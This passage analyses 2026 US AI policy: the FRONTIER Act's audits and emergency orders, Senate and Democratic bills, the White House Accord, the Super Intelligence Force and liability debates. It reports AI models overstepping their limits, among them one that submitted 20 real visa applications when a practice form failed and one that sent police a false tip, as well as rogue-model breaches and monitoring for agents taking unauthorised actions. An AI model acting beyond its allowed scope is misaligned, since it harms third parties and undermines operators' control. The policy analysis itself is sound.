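Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It is the most developed proposal for overseeing frontier models.

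The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to write binding rules. The duties would increase with a developer's size:

- **All frontier developers**, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
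- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety plan, register with the government and pay for an annual audit.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, would also hire a licensed auditor to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

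Counting spending as well as revenue is an improvement on the June draft, because a company can spend billions of investors' dollars on dangerous models before it earns much from customers. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, not lower them. If a new training method let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model.

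Whether the bill breaks the White House's advice depends on what counts as a "body". It gives rulemaking power to a new official inside an existing department. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little detail the bill gives about the organization behind that official, and notes that it does not mention CAISI, although the June draft had given CAISI most of the work. A sponsor could argue that one new official is not a new body, but the official would need staff to write rules and license auditors, so the bill at least goes against the spirit of the recommendation.

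### Audits and emergency orders

The licensed auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to yield new cancer treatments might pass despite a risk that would be unacceptable in one that only wrote advertisements. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the developer would make this comparison first, when it decides whether to release the model, and has a strong incentive to favor release.

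The July text also does not clearly require a developer to make the corrections an auditor recommends, unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, and the auditor would then give an opinion on whether this was enough.

An emergency order could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. The process would work as follows:

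1. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, usually after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.
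4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for up to 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it after making a new finding.

A company that used all 10 days could wait until day 40 for a decision, leaving the Secretary five days to issue the final order before the provisional one lapsed. Courts could not normally review the provisional order on its own, so a mistaken order could cost the company more than a month of sales. Defying an order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

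In June, officials used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 without such a procedure. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the government a clearer power and stop it from improvising with others. The War on the Rocks article described earlier had recommended much the same thing.

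The power would cover only extreme dangers, where a single incident could cause harm that meets the same thresholds as in the June draft. It would not cover a chatbot that contributed to many separate suicides.

### Liability and state law under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in seek fines of up to $1 million a day. It would not give injured people a new federal claim against developers, so a patient hurt in the hospital attack would still rely on state injury law.

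It does not give developers immunity either, and it has no version of the third-party clause. It shields only the licensed auditors from injury claims. If an audited model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

Without this shield, an auditing firm with $20 million in assets might refuse to examine a model because one error could expose it to a billion-dollar claim. But the shield would also give firms less reason to be careful, so the government would have to deter bad assessments mainly by threatening to revoke auditors' licenses.

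The bill's preemption is narrower than what the White House wanted. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. New York's new office would lose much of its purpose, although the state's attorney general could help enforce the federal rules.

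States could keep laws written specifically to protect minors from AI, which resolves one of the framework's ambiguities. They could also keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. That exception probably covers negligence and product liability, although an explicit reference to lawsuits would make this more certain.

The advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill because of its narrower preemption, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

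ARI still objects that the bill would preempt state rules immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The bill also drops the June draft's three-year limit on preemption. ARI warns that courts might apply the bill to ordinary risks to patients and consumers, and the wording supports that concern. The incident-reporting subject covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophes. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a medical model to report injuries to patients.

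### Trahan's November revision

The break-in at Hugging Face increased pressure for stronger rules. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wanted to add provisions on keeping models contained. He hoped for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

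Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The updated bill would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department with power to order corrections.

The July bill leaves a gap between an auditor's recommendation and an emergency order, which the power to order corrections would fill. For example, if an auditor found that a developer stored a dangerous model on poorly protected computers, the office could require better security before the danger became imminent.

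A named office would also make the conflict with the White House more obvious. If that office wrote binding rules, it would be a new federal rulemaking body, which the framework advises against. The July bill departs partly from that advice, while the November revision contradicts it.

### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of its terms. Developers would have a duty to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

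These terms are surprising because Cruz had earlier proposed long waivers from federal rules for AI companies. He wrote in September that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on biological and nuclear risks. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, but who would run the tests was still contentious.

A power to block models would be the approval power that Kratsios rejected in March, at least for the models it covered. Congress could give the power to the Commerce Secretary, so it might not need a new rulemaking body. The proposal therefore conflicts more with the administration's reasons for its advice than with the wording of that advice.

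The duty of care would be a general standard, but narrower than Blackburn's. It would cover catastrophes caused by a few companies' models, while hers would cover many kinds of foreseeable harm to users. Its effect would depend on who could enforce it. If victims could, a developer might face thousands of claims after a single disaster.

The negotiators would override state AI laws, giving the White House much of what it wanted on preemption. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies opposed such a trade in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026). The groups said a federal law should, at a minimum, set binding safety standards, require independent audits and let states add stricter rules.

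### Democratic plans and the proposed ban

Democrats announced two plans on the same Wednesday in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. One, a draft from a House Democrat, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The other, a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, addresses catastrophic risks.

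The House draft rejects the White House's preference for limiting developers' liability. Cantwell's plan challenges the framework's approach to national security risks from frontier models. The framework mentions these risks but calls only for government agencies to have the technical capacity to understand them.

The SAFE AI Act has support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the act's outline on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's revision. Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican from Utah. A sweeping safety law would go beyond the White House's recommendations.

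Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject the framework most completely. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with traits the sponsors regard as precursors. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the list of precursors is broad enough to cover existing systems.

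Bills that rely on a duty of care or licensed audits are based on the assumption that companies can make advanced AI safe enough to release. Sanders and Casar do not think Congress should let companies try under present conditions, so compensation rules would be secondary. But if their opponents are right about how broad the ban is, it would also stop useful work on systems that pose no comparable danger.

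Sanders described AI as a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again called for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will take control of Congress in January after midterm elections that many have called a "blue tidal wave", according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will expire on 3 January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Durbin and Lummis did not seek re-election, so the AI LEAD and RISE Acts will each need a new lead sponsor in the Senate.

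The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills get a vote. That should make it harder to pass broad preemption without strong federal duties in return. It may also help bills like the AI LEAD Act, though that bill already had a Republican sponsor and still did not pass.

President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will therefore find it easier to block the White House's recommendations than to enact opposite ones. A compromise like the FRONTIER Act, which offers Republicans some preemption and Democrats a regulator with real powers, may have the best chance of passing.

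Democrats are also divided. Trahan accepts some preemption to get federal oversight, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed her June draft. Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Congress can investigate AI companies without a new statute or the president's signature. WilmerHale expects congressional inquiries to begin early in the new term and advises AI companies to review their records and past dealings with the government. It also warns them to make sure any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A developer that promises careful testing may soon have to show a committee what tests it ran.

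## Has the administration kept to its own recommendations?

The White House addressed its recommendations to Congress, so the executive branch could not strictly break them, but it could do what it had advised Congress not to do. Between March and early December 2026, it did not set up a new federal body with power to make AI rules, but it became much more involved in how companies test and release their models. On liability, senior officials threatened in September and October to use existing law against developers. In November, the White House's AI task force advised agencies to be more lenient with companies that report incidents.

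### Voluntary testing before release

Under President Trump's order of 2 June, developers may give the government 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model" before releasing it. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count after consulting other officials, including Kratsios. The NSA also runs classified tests of what the models can do, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

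The order gives these officials no power over developers. A company can refuse to take part. It can also take part, learn that its model is good at hacking banks, and still release it on day 31. EY expects that mandatory review would need legislation, except where the government makes it a condition of doing business with a company. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon may therefore find the tests hard to refuse.

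The NSA is an existing agency and does not make rules for AI companies, so the order is compatible with the advice against a new rulemaking body. The order also closely follows the framework's request that Congress make sure national security agencies could understand frontier models, partly by consulting their developers (White House, 2026), although it started that work without Congress.

An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House shelved it after some of its own officials and the industry objected that it could hold back innovation.

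Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the weaker version the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasized that it kept to voluntary cooperation. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

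Within weeks, the government was influencing model releases without any mandatory process. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Both companies complained that the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. No new body was involved, but the government did far more than leave AI to sector regulators and industry standards.

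### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave the NSA 60 days to work out which models it would cover, and the White House finalized its testing framework in August. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and a hacker could learn from them. The reason for keeping the definition of a covered model secret is less clear. A smaller developer can't easily volunteer for testing if it doesn't know whether its model qualifies.

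The secrecy also suggests that the framework is not a rule in the legal sense. Agencies have to publish binding rules in the Federal Register, and they generally can't enforce an unpublished rule against a company that hasn't seen it. The framework may still affect what developers do, but outsiders can't check whether the government treats developers alike.

### A watchdog modeled on FINRA

In July the administration considered something much closer to a regulator, an independent body that would vet AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal republished.

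The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join it. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis had published a similar idea the same week. Under his plan, independent technical experts would review models, with industry funding and federal supervision. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. Companies had complained that the government's earlier interventions were unpredictable, so a body with known procedures appealed to them.

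It is debatable whether an AI version of FINRA would go against the March advice. Supporters could argue that it would be private rather than federal, that the SEC is an existing agency, and that the industry would help write the standards. But if developers had to follow its rules or stop selling their models, it would do the work of a federal rulemaking body under a different legal form.

The watchdog's legal form could also cause problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may use government power only under an agency's supervision. An AI watchdog would also need an agency's supervision, and the SEC's expertise is in securities. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law, since the SEC's existing powers do not cover the safety of AI models. Bloomberg's sources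 could not say what the SEC's role would be or who would pay for the new body.

The administration had not created such a body by early December. Still, the plan shows that a cabinet member was willing to consider a regulator four months after the White House advised against one.

### The White House Accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

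1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they hack into systems they were not supposed to enter.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

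Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills on a computer with no internet connection. The engineers would isolate the computer, and the internal team would check the isolation. The outside auditor might then try to get past it, and the board committee would read about any weaknesses they found. This system might well have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face.

No one can require a company to follow the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation. That makes it the clearest example so far of the March framework's "industry-led standards", especially as the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

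The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Even this does not contradict the advice against a new rulemaking body, because Congress could write the four layers into a statute and let an existing agency enforce them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

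### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, would help to lead it. Clayton is its chairman, and Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, are vice chairs.

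The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

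The Force is a new federal body concerned with AI, so whether the administration has followed its own advice against creating one depends on the word "rulemaking". Congress has given the Force no power to write binding rules, but its leaders have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and, slowly, write its own rules. The Force's members can therefore agree on what they want from developers and leave one member to apply the pressure, without the Force issuing a rule.

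### Auditors by December and standards by January

The accord set no dates for its commitments. On 3 December, after the Force met the companies, the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
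- **By 31 January 2027**, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- **Also by 31 January**, it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit. Stan points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The accord sends their findings to the company's own board. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, receive a bad report the next summer and keep its model on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government would license the auditors and could suspend a model they found dangerous enough.

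The January standards are also weaker than they may sound. In the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House called them "minimum internal standards", which suggests each company will write its own. A common standard would make it easier to tell which company had fallen behind. Clayton said in November that he was still working with the companies on shared standards.

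If a company missed a deadline, the White House could criticize it or threaten its government contracts, and the FTC could investigate whether the company had deceived customers by breaking a promise. Neither could fine it simply for having no auditor. The deadlines are therefore consistent with the March advice, but they mean that the White House is now supervising safety work it once left to the companies.

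### Bessent rejects a liability exemption

In March the White House was worried about too much liability, but by September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed exempting AI companies from it. On 15 September Juan Vargas, a Democratic congressman, asked him what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent replied that the government should not grant the liability exemption the companies were asking for, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", and urged both chambers of Congress not to consider a waiver.

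He repeated the point on CNBC six days later. *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's management and said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted. He found it outrageous for companies to warn of a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability.

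This is the economists' case for liability, but it applies poorly to Bessent's own example, because an AI catastrophe on that scale would leave no one to sue.

### What the companies had asked for

Bessent's description does not match what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly requested. In an essay he had just published, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards.

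A waiver for conversations most likely concerns antitrust law. Competitors who agree to delay their products can face prosecution, and customers can sue them for three times their losses. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to postpone their next models by six months, they would want to know beforehand that the agreement was legal. An antitrust waiver would not stop a family from suing over a death or a company from suing over a hack.

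According to Pringle, Amodei's essay also supported legally binding safety standards, which a company would hardly request if it only wanted to avoid responsibility. Altman backed Amodei's plan and called on governments to put guardrails around the technology.

Bessent had better grounds for his complaint about OpenAI. FedScoop notes that the company had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused with AI. But that was a state bill from before the September debate. Bessent may also have had private requests in mind. On the public evidence, he combined one company's narrow request about antitrust with another's support for a broader limit on lawsuits.

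### Sacks and Ferguson on existing law

Sacks continued to advise Trump after his term as special adviser ended. According to Stanciuc, he and Bessent both argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. In July, Sacks blamed a strong new Chinese model partly on America "tying itself in knots", including by pushing for government approval of models.

Ferguson also prefers enforcing existing law to making new rules, and he has an agency that can do it. By October he was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while helping to lead the task force that was negotiating with them. His dual role gives the task force more influence than its lack of legal powers would suggest. It could also make companies less candid in meetings, since he may later sue them.

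Trump's own position was less clear. In a September post, he said the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### The October warning

On 9 October the Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stanciuc.

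Anthropic had just disclosed several episodes from its own tests. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, none of which the department processed. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, which Anthropic detected in late September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both cases.

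Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the warning a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. It was the closest the administration came to a rule after March, because it applied to a whole industry, concerned future conduct and was worded as an obligation. But a real rule would have needed authority from Congress, and it would have defined an incident and set a penalty, whereas the Force threatened only unspecified consequences.

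The government supplied some of the missing definitions a week later, in voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines near misses separately, and the three agencies want reports of both. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the guidance does not treat the event as primarily a control incident.

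That last distinction resembles the one behind the third-party clause. No outsider was behind the visa applications, so a state that penalized Anthropic for them would not be punishing it for someone else's conduct.

### The November advice on regulatory liability

A frank incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, so a company that expects a fine has a reason to write less down.

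On 12 November the Force tried to reduce that fear. Officials recommended that agencies ease their policies on liability for cyber incidents so that AI companies would report critical ones, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal. Agencies would limit "regulatory liability" for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Officials also said that older standards for taking action after cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

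The White House did not publish the advice, and Bloomberg's account comes from one unnamed official, so the advice's exact scope is uncertain. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the same meeting, describes a discussion of how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. The relief might therefore also cover victims, such as a bank that admits it was hacked, which is quite different from covering a developer whose model did the hacking.

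"Regulatory liability" most naturally means fines and other action by federal agencies. Agencies cannot cancel a family's lawsuit or a state attorney general's case, so the advice would not affect the suits over chatbots and suicide. The Force also only made a recommendation, which an agency could decline, and the reports do not say whether Ferguson would apply it to the companies the FTC is investigating.

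The Federal Aviation Administration has set a good precedent for offering leniency in return for information. Since the 1970s, it has waived penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a program run by NASA. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The November policy could also reveal problems that officials would otherwise never hear about, but without similar limits, a company could escape any federal penalty for a reckless test by reporting it.

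Eastland calls the advice a turnaround from earlier threats to use current law against companies with unsafe products. The advice is in some tension with the October warning, although both have the same purpose. The Force threatened companies that hid incidents in October, then offered them a reward for reporting in November. The advice contrasts more sharply with Bessent's earlier testimony that liability itself would keep AI safe.

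### December guidance for prosecutors

The Justice Department took a middle course in its 3 December guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that develop or use AI. The department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*), and its nine-page memo "creates no new legal obligations". A company will not be criminally liable just because an AI system behaves in unplanned ways, but prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness.

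A company can earn credit for finding a problem early, fixing it and reporting it, but it will not earn much for simply instructing a model to follow the law. In a statement from the Department of Justice (2026), Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the department's AI task force, encouraged companies to limit what agents are authorized to do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing".

The memo also cites the White House Accord's advice on internal controls, which could give a voluntary promise some legal weight. If a company ignored the accord and its agent then broke into a hospital's network, prosecutors could ask why it had no outside auditor when its competitors did. No rule would have required the company to hire one, but its decision not to could still affect whether the government charged it.

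### The case that the administration reversed itself

The evidence for a reversal is mostly officials' attitudes and informal pressure. The March framework's only measure for dangerous frontier models was to help national security agencies understand them. The White House then drafted a mandatory test, pressed two companies to change or withdraw models, and considered an SEC-backed watchdog. By December it was setting dates for outside audits. Eastland reports that a series of breaches by rogue models made public concern too hard for the administration to ignore.

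The administration's position on liability changed at least as much. The 2025 Action Plan and the March framework both treated too much liability as a problem. Six months after the framework, the Treasury Secretary told Congress that liability was the best guarantee of safety. Existing negligence law is one of the most open-ended forms of liability.

But a full reversal would require the administration to support what it had opposed. It did not ask Congress for a new regulator or broader liability. It dropped the mandatory test before Trump signed the order, and Bessent mainly asked Congress to leave the law alone.

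### The case that it was consistent

On the other reading, the administration always preferred existing law to new rules and objected only to states punishing developers for other people's crimes. This fits its record on a regulator well. The June order, the accord, the October guidance and the December memo all avoid creating new legal duties. EY notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and Kratsios had rejected an approval body on the day the framework was released. The export controls were severe, but an existing agency imposed them under an existing power.

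It also explains part of the record on liability. Most of the incidents that alarmed officials in the summer and fall happened in the companies' own tests. OpenAI could not blame a criminal customer for the break-in at Hugging Face, so Bessent could hold OpenAI's management responsible without contradicting the third-party clause.

The reading has three weaknesses on liability. First, the administration objected to more than state penalties. Its warning about open-ended liability concerned federal law, and its FTC had set aside the order against Rytr, a federal case based on existing law.

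Second, Bessent's principle is broader than the third-party clause allows. "What they build and generate" would include a fake nude photo that Grok made at a user's request. That request would be unlawful in many states, so the clause could protect the developer from a state penalty for an image its own model generated. Bessent did not explain how the two positions fit together. The existing liability law that he and Sacks praise is also mostly state law, which the framework asked Congress to restrict.

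Third, a preference for existing law does not explain why agencies should apply it less strictly for a year. The best defense is that the government needs the information more than the fines, which may be right but is a different argument from Bessent's. This leniency also gives some support to CSET researchers' suspicion that the White House would take responsibilities away from the states without taking them on itself. The third-party clause would limit state penalties, and the November advice would limit federal ones.

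The administration was therefore fairly consistent about a regulator but much less consistent about liability. As its view of the danger changed, it still avoided binding rules and relied instead on private requests, public warnings and one use of export controls. These methods are quick, but developers cannot easily predict them or challenge them in court. Companies had already complained about this in July, which is partly why a watchdog appealed to them.

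The next few months will put more strain on this approach. If a company has no auditor or standards by the end of January, the White House will have no direct way to make it comply. The Force's 120 days end less than two weeks later, and it could then recommend writing the accord's commitments into law. Having an existing agency enforce them would still be consistent with the March recommendations.
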